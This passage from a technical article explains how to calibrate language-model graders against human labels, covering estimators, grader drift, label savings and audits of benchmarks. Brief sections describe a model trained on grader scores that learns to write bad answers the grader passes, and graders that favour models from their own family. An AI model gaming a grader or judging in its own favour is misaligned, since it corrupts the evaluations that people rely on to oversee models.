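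The map passed the check for three of the four new systems but failed for the unhelpful one, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. All five systems had answered the same prompts, so the failure came entirely from the kind of answers the unhelpful system gave. Comparing only the prompts in the calibration and deployment sets would have shown no difference.

Fitting the map raised the share of system pairs ranked correctly from 91% to 94%, averaged over many sample sizes and numbers of labels. The gain was modest partly because raw scores already ranked these systems well. Intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the map contained it about 95% of the time. These coverage figures exclude the unhelpful system, so they apply only where the calibration carries over.

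An error of 31 points is easy to detect, but smaller errors can also change a decision. In the running example, applying the table of expected labels to the model with more persuasive mistakes gives an estimate of 56% when the truth is 50%. A check at the 5% level would detect this error only about 28% of the time with 100 fresh labels and about half the time with 200. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluator also reports the interval for the average difference. A calibration fitted on 1,000 labels may have a stated margin of 2.5 points, but a check with 100 fresh labels can confirm it only to within about 9 points.

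Fresh labels can also correct the old map's estimate. If the evaluator chose them at random, adding their average difference from the map's predictions to that estimate removes its bias for the new model. This is PPI with the table's expected labels in place of the raw verdicts. In the example, 100 labels would give a margin of about 9 points, slightly narrower than the 10 points from the labels alone. Landesberg and Narayan mention this adjustment but prefer to refit the map, because the adjustment corrects only the average. A map can still overrate wordy answers and underrate short ones by amounts that cancel. They suggest calculating the average difference within ten bands of scores to look for such errors, though 100 labels would leave only ten per band.

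They also tested a way to avoid generating new answers. The evaluator keeps the old model's answers and gives more weight to those the new model would have been likely to write. This ranked pairs of systems correctly only 38% of the time, or 47% after they stabilised the weights, while guessing would achieve 50%. The method did poorly partly because the old model seldom wrote the kind of answer the new one typically gives. For the three systems that actually differed from the old model, only 19% to 49% of its answers were of that kind. Errors in the calculated probabilities also made the rankings worse. Generating and grading new answers is far safer.

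### Graders that favour their own family

A grader that is lenient towards models from its own family has different error rates for different models, so a shared calibration can't correct this bias and may enlarge it. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 50%, but the running example's grader has a specificity of only 0.6 for the model from its own family. That model gets a raw pass rate of 65%, and the other gets 60%. The shared correction divides this gap by J, which increases the false lead from 5 points to more than 8.

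*Play Favorites* measured favouritism, and Landesberg and Narayan also found that GPT-4o-mini graded its own programs too generously. Its calibrated scores were on average 6.5 points higher than the true results, which came from unit tests.

However, graders do not always favour models from their own family. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B passed only 67% of Gemma 3's answers, although 77% were correct, and it overrated Qwen. Mistral Large made the same mistakes, which suggests that something about Gemma 3's reasoning misled both graders. Using a grader from an unrelated company would therefore not have prevented these errors. Calibrating the grader separately for each model accounts for differences in error rates, whatever their cause.

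### When the grader changes

Human labels describe the outputs, so they remain usable when the grader changes. Fiedler notes that the evaluator can run the new grader on the old calibration set and estimate its error rates without new human labels. The labelled outputs must still represent the deployment set, and the new grader must rescore that set. Combining the new grader's verdicts with the old grader's error rates creates the same kind of bias as a change of model.

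*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight models on 348 research proposals and found that the newer versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment for strictness could make the two versions' scores match.

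Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the main test the same score, so its scores were no longer informative. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. If an organisation had selected the top 30% of proposals, updating from version 3.1 would have changed 59% of the selection. Much of that change came from noise in the old version, and Zhang and Yang attribute only about 14 percentage points to the update. On code reviews, version 3.2 still separated good work from bad, so an evaluator has to test a new grader on the task it will perform.

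Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new grader version before relying on it, using about 200 grader calls on a fixed set of examples. The evaluator first checks whether scores have bunched together, for instance with more than half on one value, and does not use the grader if they have. The evaluator then checks whether the old and new versions rank the examples more differently than repeated runs of either version do. If so, the evaluator has to rescore everything with the new version. If the ranking is stable and only the overall score level has moved, recalibration is enough.

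They set these thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried them on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed the cutoff on 12.5% of the audit examples. On the larger set, the disagreement rate was 33%, which recalibration reduced to 19%. The audit correctly showed that the new version was stricter but badly understated how many decisions would change. Since grader calls cost much less than human labels, rescoring everything is usually the simplest choice.

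A company may also change a grader without telling anyone. If the average score then falls, the evaluator doesn't know whether the outputs got worse or the grader changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, a fixed set of human-labelled outputs that the current grader rescores at regular intervals. Changes to the evaluated system can't affect the anchors, so a shift in the gap between their grader scores and human labels must come from the grader.

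In the main test, the grader scored one randomly chosen anchor for every five new outputs. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries. With 50 anchors and one scored for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. Detection was also slow, typically coming about 500 outputs after the change.

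Li's monitor uses the anytime-valid bets described earlier. The usual alternative, an ordinary significance test repeated on recent scores, raised a false alarm in 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams where nothing had changed.

Anchors contain only old outputs, so they can't reveal grading errors that occur only on new ones. If a new model's mistakes are more persuasive, the grader will overrate the model while scoring the anchors exactly as before. The monitor would show no change in the grader, and the evaluator might mistake the higher scores for real progress. Finding that error requires human labels on the new outputs.

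### Selecting and training on the grader's score

Developers often use a grader to choose outputs as well as to measure them. A system may write eight answers to each question and show the user one that the grader passes. If every answer were an independent draw from the running example, the grader would pass at least one answer for 99.9% of questions. Since 75% of the answers it passes are good, the true pass rate of the answers shown would be about 75%.

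When answers are selected by verdict alone, the table of expected labels gives the correct 75%, because the selection doesn't change how often a passed answer is good. PPI gives 90%. The misclassification correction gives 117%, which is impossible and so shows that the old error rates no longer apply.

Real answers to the same question, however, are not independent. Suppose the model always answers half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly. Eight answers to a question the model gets wrong give the grader eight chances to make a mistake, and it passes at least one of them 94% of the time. Going from one answer per question to eight raises the grader's pass rate from 60% to 97%, but the true pass rate stays at 50%. The table of expected labels now gives 73%. An evaluator who sees only the verdicts can't tell these two situations apart.

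Choosing between models has a similar effect. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true pass rate of 50%, and the grader's specificity has a standard deviation of 0.05 across them. The highest measured pass rate will typically be about 4 points too high, or 6 after a shared correction. Grading more answers won't reduce this error, because it comes from how the grader treats that version's style. Landesberg and Narayan also warn that comparing many systems makes the apparent winner look too good.

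Training on the grader's score can do more damage than selection, because the model can learn to write new kinds of answers. In the running example, 35% of outputs are bad and fail the grader. Training might turn these into good answers or into bad answers that the grader passes, and either change would raise the pass rate by the same amount. If the model learned only to write bad answers that pass, the grader could eventually pass everything while about half of the answers remained bad.

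Zhang and Yang looked for a mild form of this by having a model revise research proposals over six rounds in response to a grader. They found no sign that the revisions exploited that particular grader. But the test used at most 40 proposals, could rule out only fairly large effects, and optimized against the grader far less than training would, so it provides little reassurance about a model trained for thousands of steps on a grader's scores. Labels collected before training are a poor guide for such a model. People should label a random sample of what it writes after training, preferably on questions the training did not use.

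### Deciding when to label again

An evaluator can settle many cases without new human work, provided that somebody has kept the calibration outputs, their human labels, the grader's version and its exact prompt. A reasonable order is:

1. If only the grader or its prompt has changed, run the new grader on the old labelled outputs and on the deployment set, then fit the calibration again. Stop if its scores have bunched together or the interval for J includes zero.

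2. If the model, the questions or the period has changed, start with checks that need no labels. With stable error rates, the running example's grader can pass no less than 30% of outputs (1 − specificity) and no more than 90% (its sensitivity). A pass rate clearly outside that range shows that the old error rates have changed. For graders that give scores, Landesberg and Narayan also suggest a warning when more than 5% of new scores fall outside the range in the calibration set. Passing these checks proves little, since the model with more persuasive mistakes had an unremarkable pass rate of 70%.

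3. Label a random sample of the new outputs before making any important claim about them. Go straight to this step if a developer selected or trained the model on the grader's score, or if the models under comparison are close. For rough exploratory work, Landesberg and Narayan accept postponing it.

4. Choose the sample size from the error that would change the decision. In the running example, measuring the grader's average error to within 10 points takes about 75 labels, and to within 5 points about 290.

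5. Compare the old calibration with the new labels. For a fitted map, calculate the average difference between predicted and actual labels. For the misclassification correction, compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Keep the old calibration only if the intervals rule out a change large enough to matter. Otherwise, use the new labels as the calibration set, normally with PPI++.

6. For a continuing stream of outputs, repeat the sampling on a fixed schedule and after every known change to the model. Use anchors between samples to watch the grader, and an anytime-valid test if anyone will look at the results before the scheduled date. Replace the anchors when the organisation changes its definition of a good answer, because their old labels then record a standard that no longer applies.

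## When a calibrated grader saves human labels

Since each new model needs fresh human labels, an evaluator could average those labels and skip the grader. The grader is worth using only if it gives a narrower margin of error for the same money.

### How many labels a grader is worth

Human labels vary from one output to the next, and the grader's verdicts account for part of that variation. In the running example, half of the outputs are good, so the labels have a variance of 0.25. The grader passes 60% of the outputs, and 75% of those are good, which gives a variance of 0.188. It fails the other 40%, and 12.5% of those are good, which gives a variance of 0.109. The weighted average of these two variances is 0.156, or 62.5% of the original variance. The grader's verdicts account for the other 37.5%, which is r², the squared correlation between verdicts and labels.

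The evaluator can average the explained part over all 10,000 outputs, so it adds almost no error. Only the unexplained part depends on the m human labels. An efficient estimator such as PPI++ therefore has

variance = label variance × (1 − r²) / m

Human labels alone have a variance of label variance / m. To match the efficient estimator without a grader, people would have to label

**equivalent human labels = m / (1 − r²)**

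In the running example, 200 labels are worth 200 / 0.625, or 320. This assumes an unlimited supply of graded outputs. For a limited supply, Arawjo replaces r² with r² × (1 − labelled outputs / all outputs), which reduces the figure to 316 with 10,000 outputs.

| r² | 200 labels are worth | Labels needed to match 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 222 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 160 |
| 0.375 | 320 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 |
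| 0.7 | 667 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 20 |

The last column is a floor that no amount of extra grading can lower. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* calculates how quickly an evaluator approaches it. With an r² of 0.7 and 2,000 graded outputs, 65 human labels give the same precision as 200 without the grader, which is close to the floor of 60. Extra grading helps very little when the grader is weak. At an r² of 0.1, matching the precision of 100 human labels takes 95 labels with 200 graded outputs and 92 with 400. At an r² of 0.8, the same doubling reduces the number of labels needed from 33 to 25.

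Arawjo simulated how much these savings help significance tests and suggests two thresholds for r². Arawjo considers a grader worthwhile at 0.4 or above. At 0.4, human labels combined with the grader were as effective as about 1.5 times as many labels without it, and at 0.6, about 2.3 times as many. Arawjo advises dropping the grader below 0.2, because the gain at that level was only 6% in the worst case. For pass/fail grades, the r² thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2 correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The running example's grader has an r² of 0.375, just short of the 0.4 threshold.

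### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it judges, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the grader scores.

The proof compares the model's true pass rate with the grader's rate of agreement with the human labels. The theorem assumes that agreement is at least 50% and no higher than the true pass rate. It also assumes pass/fail labels, random sampling, and an unbiased estimator that uses only the grader's verdicts and the human labels, without modelling the questions.

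Dorner and colleagues first show that no such estimator can have a lower variance than PPI++ with its best weight, using the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. The saving therefore cannot exceed 1 / (1 − r²). They then find the largest possible r².

Take a model that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a grader that agrees with people on 90% of them. The grader makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are bad answers to find. Its value depends on where those mistakes fall:

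| The grader's 100 mistakes | Answers it fails | Bad answers among them | r² | 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on good answers | 200 | 100 | 0.44 | 360 |
| Half on good, half on bad | 100 | 50 | 0.20 | 249 |
| All on bad answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Even in the best case, half of the answers the grader fails are good. The largest possible saving factor is twice the true pass rate, which is 1.8 here and approaches 2 as the pass rate approaches 100%. Dorner and colleagues derive the limit by maximising r² over every combination of specificity, agreement and pass rate that the assumption allows. They also prove that it holds for PPI++ when the grader gives probabilities instead of verdicts, under a matching assumption about the probabilities.

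The grader in the last row agrees with people 90% of the time and saves no labels at all.

If the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion to the ratio of bad outputs to grader mistakes. A grader with half as many mistakes as there are bad outputs could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of 4, and one with a tenth as many could reduce it by up to a factor of 20. Real graders can fall well below these limits. The running example's grader makes 2,000 mistakes on a set with 5,000 bad outputs, which gives a limit of 5, but its actual factor is 1.6.

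Dorner and colleagues then calculated the best possible saving on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the judge answered each question itself, and its answer replaced the official one. With GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the factor stayed below 2 except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's preferences replaced those of experts, the factor approached 2 for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

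Using the judge's probabilities raised the savings on MMLU, but the factor stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects helped little. The factor exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge.

The theorem's main weakness is that it compares the grader's agreement rate to the model's pass rate. This comparison makes sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, as in the MMLU experiment. A grader with a reference answer or unit tests has a much easier task than the model, and Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings are then possible. The theorem's assumption also cannot hold for a model that passes less than half the time. The limit matters most for strong models on tasks they nearly always get right, where a grader must be even more accurate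 to find the few failures.

This is also why better graders do not always save more labels. If the running example's grader keeps its sensitivity and specificity but the model improves until 95% of its outputs are good, r² falls from 0.375 to 0.15. The same 200 labels combined with the grader are then equivalent to only about 236 labels without it.

### When the misclassification correction beats human labels alone

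With its weight of 1/J, the misclassification correction gives the grader more weight than is efficient. The variance formula then gives

equivalent human labels = m × r² / (1 − r²)

In the running example, this is 200 × 0.375 / 0.625, or 120. Because 120 is less than 200, the correction had a wider margin than the 200 human labels alone. The correction gives a narrower margin than the human labels alone only if r² is above 0.5.

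Lee and colleagues derive the same condition in terms of sensitivity and specificity. When the two are equal and the true pass rate is 50%, r equals Youden's J. J must then exceed √0.5, or about 0.707, which requires sensitivity and specificity above about 0.854. At other pass rates the grader has to be better. With both at 0.90, the correction saves human labels when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. With both at 0.95, it does so between 6% and 94%.

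Dorner and colleagues' theorem shows that r² is at most 0.5 whenever the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. In that case, the correction can never do better than the human labels it uses.

Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. One of the seven, GPT-4.1-mini, did meet it when estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences, so whether a judge meets the condition can depend on the task.

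A grader that fails this test may still save labels with PPI++. With an r² of 0.4, for example, 200 labels are worth 133 with the correction and 333 with PPI++. The test also assumes that people label outputs from the deployment set. If the labels come from an older set with a different true pass rate, the correction may still be the better choice.

### What recent graders save

Measurements from 2026 mostly show savings well below a factor of 2. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's error rates on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and other models. When the other model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.64, so r² was about 0.22, and 200 human labels combined with the grader would be worth about 256 labels alone. When it was Qwen3-235B, r² was about 0.02, and the 200 labels would be worth 204. These figures are rough because each comes from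 fewer than 50 labels. In an earlier comparison of 21 judges on MT-Bench, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a kappa of 0.51, which is between Arawjo's two thresholds.

Noise in the human labels also limits the saving, because r² cannot exceed the labels' reliability. For the raters with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, even a perfect grader would have an r² of only 0.72 with their labels. Adding its grades to 200 labels would estimate the raters' own pass rate about as precisely as 725 labels alone. A single Chatbot Arena vote is one person's preference and probably much noisier, so a stronger grader may add little there.

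Using the grader better can help more than switching to a newer model. Kola and colleagues raised the correlation with human scores on SummEval from 0.60 to 0.74 by combining several ratings. If those correlations held for new outputs, the factor by which the grader reduces the number of human labels needed would rise from about 1.6 to 2.2.

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) adapts a judge to human ratings and reports a gain of up to 39% in effective sample size on two HelpSteer rating tasks. The experiment reserved 40% of each test set for calibration and did not count those labels in the labeling budget. With 1,000 prompts, 400 would be reserved for calibration, and about 60 of the other 600 would be labeled for evaluation. A 39% gain on 60 labels is equivalent to about 23 extra labels, far fewer than the 400 used for calibration. The method could still save labels overall if an evaluator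 already had the 400 labels or reused the adapted judge many times.

*The RAT* (2026) tested a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, on systems that look up documents before answering. It added the judge's verdicts to 200 human-annotated samples and found that large numbers of verdicts could not replace even modest amounts of human annotation. The judge wrongly passed so many outputs that each verdict carried little information.

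### Why some reported savings are much larger

Some studies use a second language model as the trusted reference. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts. Its method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of five points. The reference was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on other comparisons. Two language models can agree with each other far more closely than either does with people, so this result may overstate the savings in human labels. The savings were smaller when the method had to learn its settings from 200 fully labelled examples, and also on a question-answering task with human labels. The same caution applies to Landesberg and Narayan's tests of *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which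 used GPT-5 as the reference.

Other studies need only a ranking, which can be right even if every pass rate is wrong. In a simulation by Dorner and colleagues, a judge with only 60% accuracy but random errors ranked ten models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B, used as a judge, had 79% accuracy but got the order of the same models badly wrong because its errors depended on which model it was grading.

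Correcting the scores can even make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models whose human win rates ran from 21% to 85%, over 100 random splits of the data:

| Judge | Share of comparisons used for calibration | Exact ranking from raw scores | Exact ranking after misclassification correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
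| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so a correction based on few labels mostly added noise. But an evaluator still needs human labels to tell whether a judge ranks like GPT-4.1 or like Gemini 3 Flash.

The number of human labels needed also depends on how much the models' pass rates differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference near a 50% pass rate, an evaluator needs about 98 human labels per model. A 2-point difference takes about 9,800. The running example's grader reduces both figures by the same proportion, to about 61 and 6,100. A study of very different models can therefore succeed with a few dozen labels, but much of that success comes from the size of the difference rather than the grader.

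The choice of baseline can exaggerate a saving even further. Suppose an evaluator uses a calibrated grader and labels 200 of 10,000 outputs. Without the grader, a random sample of 316 labels would give the same precision, so the grader has saved 116 labels, or 37%. The evaluator could claim a saving of 98% by comparing the 200 labels with all 10,000 outputs instead.

Some studies count savings in grader calls. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses a judge that favours one position to find the best few models in a larger group. With a budget of 120, correcting the bias raised the share of top models found from 0.50 to 0.61, and choosing the comparisons more cleverly as well raised it to 0.82. The paper concludes that correcting a cheap judge is more cost-effective than paying for a frontier one. This helps in choosing a judge, but it does not measure how many human labels the judge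 replaces. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the effective number of votes in a panel is also separate from the number of human labels replaced.

### Including the cost of the grader

So far, grading has been free. Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how to divide a budget when it is not. For a score already fitted to human labels, their rule for the share of graded outputs that people should label becomes

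share to label = √[(cost of a verdict / cost of a human label) × (1 − r²) / r²]

Suppose a human label costs $5 and a verdict costs 5 cents. In the running example, the share is √(0.01 × 1.67), or 13%. A budget of $1,000 would buy 200 human labels and no grading. Under the rule, it would buy about 186 labels and 1,400 verdicts, which together are worth about 276 labels. Grading all 10,000 outputs would use half the money. The other half would buy 100 labels, which together with the verdicts would be worth only 159, fewer than the 200 the evaluator could have bought without a grader.

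At this r², the grader saves money only if a verdict costs less than about 12% of the price of a human label. For a grader with an r² of 0.15, the limit is about 4%. A single call to a language model usually costs much less than that, but a panel of large models or an agent that runs code for several minutes might not, especially if the human labels come from inexpensive crowdworkers.

Labels used to improve the grader's prompt also count toward the total, since the evaluator cannot reuse them for the estimate. If 50 of 200 labels go into tuning, the remaining 150 are worth 240 used without the grader. If 75 go into tuning, the grader no longer offers an advantage over human labels alone. An evaluator who uses the same grader for several models needs the tuning labels only once.

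### Deciding from a pilot sample

The evaluator should first calculate how many human labels they would need without a grader. Estimating a pass rate of around 50% to within five points takes 384 labels, and to within ten points takes 96. If people can label that many, there may be no reason to build a grader for this one estimate.

Otherwise, once the grader's prompt is fixed, the evaluator should have people label a random pilot of about 100 outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts. These labels can count towards the final sample as long as nobody uses them to change the grader. The evaluator then calculates r² with a confidence interval. If the aim is to compare two models, people should label both models' answers to the same questions, and the evaluator should calculate r² between the differences in grader score and the differences in human label.

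The interval matters because a pilot estimates r² imprecisely. If 100 labels gave an r² of 0.375 for the running example's grader, the 95% interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.58. With 50 labels, it would run from about 0.16 to 0.68. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* notes that its sample-size formula depends on an r² from a pilot study, and an overestimate would leave the evaluator with too few labels.

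Planning with the lower end of the interval is therefore safer. With 10,000 graded outputs, a five-point margin requires about 245 labels if r² is 0.375 and about 305 if it is 0.21. Planning for 305 saves 79 labels, or $395 at $5 each. Grading all 10,000 outputs at 5 cents each would cost $500, more than the saving. Grading only 2,000 would cost $100 and still save about 70 labels.

If the lower end of the interval is close to zero, the evaluator should collect the full number of human labels. If the whole interval is below 0.2, the grader is not worth running for this purpose. If the grader's verdicts already exist, including them with PPI++ does little harm at these sample sizes. The serious mistake is collecting too few human labels because a small pilot made the grader look better than it is.

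## Checking the grader behind a published evaluation

Readers of someone else's evaluation can't run a pilot or collect new labels, but they can often use a few published numbers to work out how good the grader was, or to see which number is missing.

### Official guidance and Fiedler's checklist

NIST, the US standards agency, introduced a first draft of US guidance, known as AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators with nine member countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is aimed at outside organisations that test AI models.

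NAAIMES tells evaluators to validate language-model judges against human judgments on a representative sample. It suggests using several judges or rubrics, measuring their agreement, and applying techniques such as prediction-powered inference. Evaluators should also keep the judge's logs along with the tested model's, so that someone else could run a newer judge on the same outputs. They should explicitly decide whether to automate the grading, because it is tempting with automated grading to measure whatever a machine can score easily.

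This advice is sensible, but it sets no minimum number of labels or level of agreement. An evaluator could claim to have followed it after checking 20 outputs or 2,000. NAAIMES also does not cover how to interpret results. It recommends using the same graders and rubrics for every model, so that a comparison reflects the outputs and not how they were judged. That is necessary but not sufficient, because a grader's error rates can differ enough between two models to make the worse one score higher.

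Fiedler's seven-point checklist is more demanding about the statistics. It has less to say about the labels, probably because Fiedler's own labels came from an answer key. Combining the two sources gives six questions, in the order in which the errors enter:

1. What did people label, and who were they? Look for the exact question, the number of raters per output, and whether they had seen the grader's verdict. A correction can only reproduce these people's judgments, mistakes included.
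2. How did the evaluator choose the labelled outputs? A random sample from the outputs being scored is best. Clear-cut examples make a grader look better than it will be on the rest.
3. How informative is the grader? Fiedler asks for sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, all with confidence intervals.
4. Did the evaluator correct the scores? If so, the report should name the method. If not, it should make clear that the figure is the grader's own pass rate.
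5. Did the evaluator calibrate the grader separately for each model? Fiedler accepts a shared calibration only with a justification, and asks for the difference in J between the models.
6. What does the interval cover? It may include chance in the choice of test questions, in the calibration labels, in repeated runs of the grader, or in only one of these.

In the last item, Fiedler says that when the answers are bad, the evaluator should weaken the claim rather than search for the correction that gives the most favourable estimate.

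### Two calculations a reader can do

Evaluators often publish an agreement rate and nothing else about the grader. If they also give the share of the labelled outputs that people passed and the share that the grader passed, a reader can recover the rest:

share passed by both = (agreement + human pass rate + grader's pass rate − 1) / 2

In the running example, the share of items that both the human and the grader passed is (0.80 + 0.50 + 0.60 − 1) / 2, or 0.45. Dividing this by the human pass rate of 0.50 gives a sensitivity of 0.9. The share that both failed is 0.80 − 0.45, or 0.35, and dividing it by the human fail rate of 0.50 gives a specificity of 0.7.

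The other calculation checks whether an interval is too narrow. The variance of a corrected pass rate can't be lower than that of an efficient estimator, which is label variance × (1 − r²) / number of human labels. With 100 labels and the running example's grader, the 95% margin is at least 7.7 points. If a report describes a calibration set of 100 outputs and gives a pass rate of 50% plus or minus one point, the interval almost certainly leaves out the uncertainty in the calibration.

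An interval for the difference between two models can also be too wide if an evaluator treats their results as unrelated. When both models answer the same questions, hard questions tend to lower both scores, so Fiedler advises keeping each question's two results together when resampling. If two models each get about half of 500 questions right, treating their results as unrelated gives a margin of 6.2 points on the difference. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the correct margin is 4.4 points.

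Statistical methods that account for differences between questions do not correct for a grader's errors. NIST AI 800-3 describes generalised linear mixed models, which can separate differences between language models from differences between questions. It applies them to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and finds that in many cases they measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But those benchmarks have answer keys, so the analysis did not have to account for grader errors.

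### HealthBench with newer judges

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how chatbots reply to health questions. A grader decides whether each reply meets written criteria. Physicians also judged some of the replies by these criteria, so anyone can test a new grader against their decisions.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested five judges this way in September and October 2026. They drew a random sample before any judging and used the human raters' majority vote as the label. They gave every judge the same criteria and did not tune the wording, so no judge scored higher because its prompt had been fitted to these labels.

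| Judge | Share of verdicts that match the human majority |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% |
| Jev | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% |

How much 79.6% agreement tells you about a judge depends on how many items pass. If the people and the judge both pass half of the items, this agreement gives a J of 0.59 and an r² of 0.35, so 200 human labels combined with the judge would be as informative as about 308 human labels alone. If they both pass 80%, it gives a J of 0.36 and an r² of 0.13, and the 200 labels would be equivalent to only 230. Rao and Callison-Burch also report Cohen's kappa for each judge, which is the better figure to look up.

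The nine-point spread matters to anyone who reads a HealthBench score produced with a substitute judge. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, HealthBench's developers refined the criteria for their own grader. That is a reasonable way to make a grader reliable, but it makes agreement measured with the original grader poor evidence about a replacement. Researchers can easily test the replacement on the existing labels. Checking a judge on a new chatbot is harder, because the labelled replies came from systems available in 2025 or earlier, and a judge may miss more of a newer system's mistakes. Researchers can therefore use the public labels to test the indicator assumption for a new judge, but not to establish representativeness for a new chatbot.

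The same study shows why the first question includes how the evaluator combined the raters' marks. For ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by people learning English, Rao and Callison-Burch averaged the marks and rounded to the nearest level, with halves rounded up. Of these averages, 46.8% fell exactly halfway between two levels, so the rounding alone raised the average label by about 0.23 of a level. The three language models matched only 14% to 30% of the labels exactly, while individual raters matched their colleagues 51% of the time. All three models marked lower than people did on average, and some of that gap must come from the rounding. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters also followed unwritten conventions. A fairly constant offset is easy to correct with human labels, so exact agreement can understate a grader's usefulness.

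### SoundnessBench and its two sets of labels

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Its main labels come from peer reviews at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and take little work to collect because the reviews already exist. However, the reviewers read a finished paper with its results, while the models see only a proposal. A reviewer might reject a paper because its experiment failed, which nobody could have known from the proposal.

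The researchers deal with this by having experts judge some of the proposals without the papers. They then score the same model predictions on those proposals against both sets of labels, so any difference in a model's score must come from the labels. Few evaluations test the training-set assumption so directly. The researchers also repeat the evaluation on proposals where the two sets of labels agree. Those labels are more trustworthy, but the proposals are probably easier too, so the results aren't a fair guide to a model's accuracy on all of them.

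Against the expert labels, the results for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, depended heavily on the prompt:

| | Standard prompt | "Aggressive" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Highly sound proposals recognised | 100% | 74.4% |
| Proposals of low soundness recognised | 5.4% | 55.6% |
| Macro F1 | 26.6 | 58.7 |
| Youden's J | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Share of proposals the model calls sound | 96% | 52% |

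J follows directly from the two recognition rates, but the last row also depends on the mix of sound and unsound proposals. That mix can be worked out from macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which varies with how common each class is. The published figures fit only one mix, in which experts judged about 26% of the proposals sound, and both prompts give the same result. With the standard prompt, the model would therefore approve almost everything in a set where experts approved about a quarter.

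An evaluator could report only that this grader recognises every sound proposal, and this would be true even though the grader is nearly useless. The aggressive prompt helps a great deal, but r² is still only about 0.07, so 200 human labels plus the model's verdicts would be about as informative as 215 human labels alone. The table also gives a reason to ask for the grader's exact prompt, since a published agreement figure for "Llama 3.3 70B as a judge" could refer to either column.

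### TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested language models as judges of proposals for AI safety research. A model sees two proposals and has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, picking correctly in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Baig and colleagues chose this task because much of safety research has no automatic test of success, and a poor choice of direction can waste months.

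The dataset started from 93 proposals by professional researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience did the labelling. For each proposal, four of them independently gave a score from 1 to 5, discussed the proposal in pairs, and revised their scores.

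The schedule allowed about six minutes to mark each proposal and four more to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The recorded discussions partly support this. In 17% of the disagreements somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know the relevant earlier work; more time would help with both. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Guerdan and colleagues' objection to a single gold label applies to these last two kinds of disagreement.

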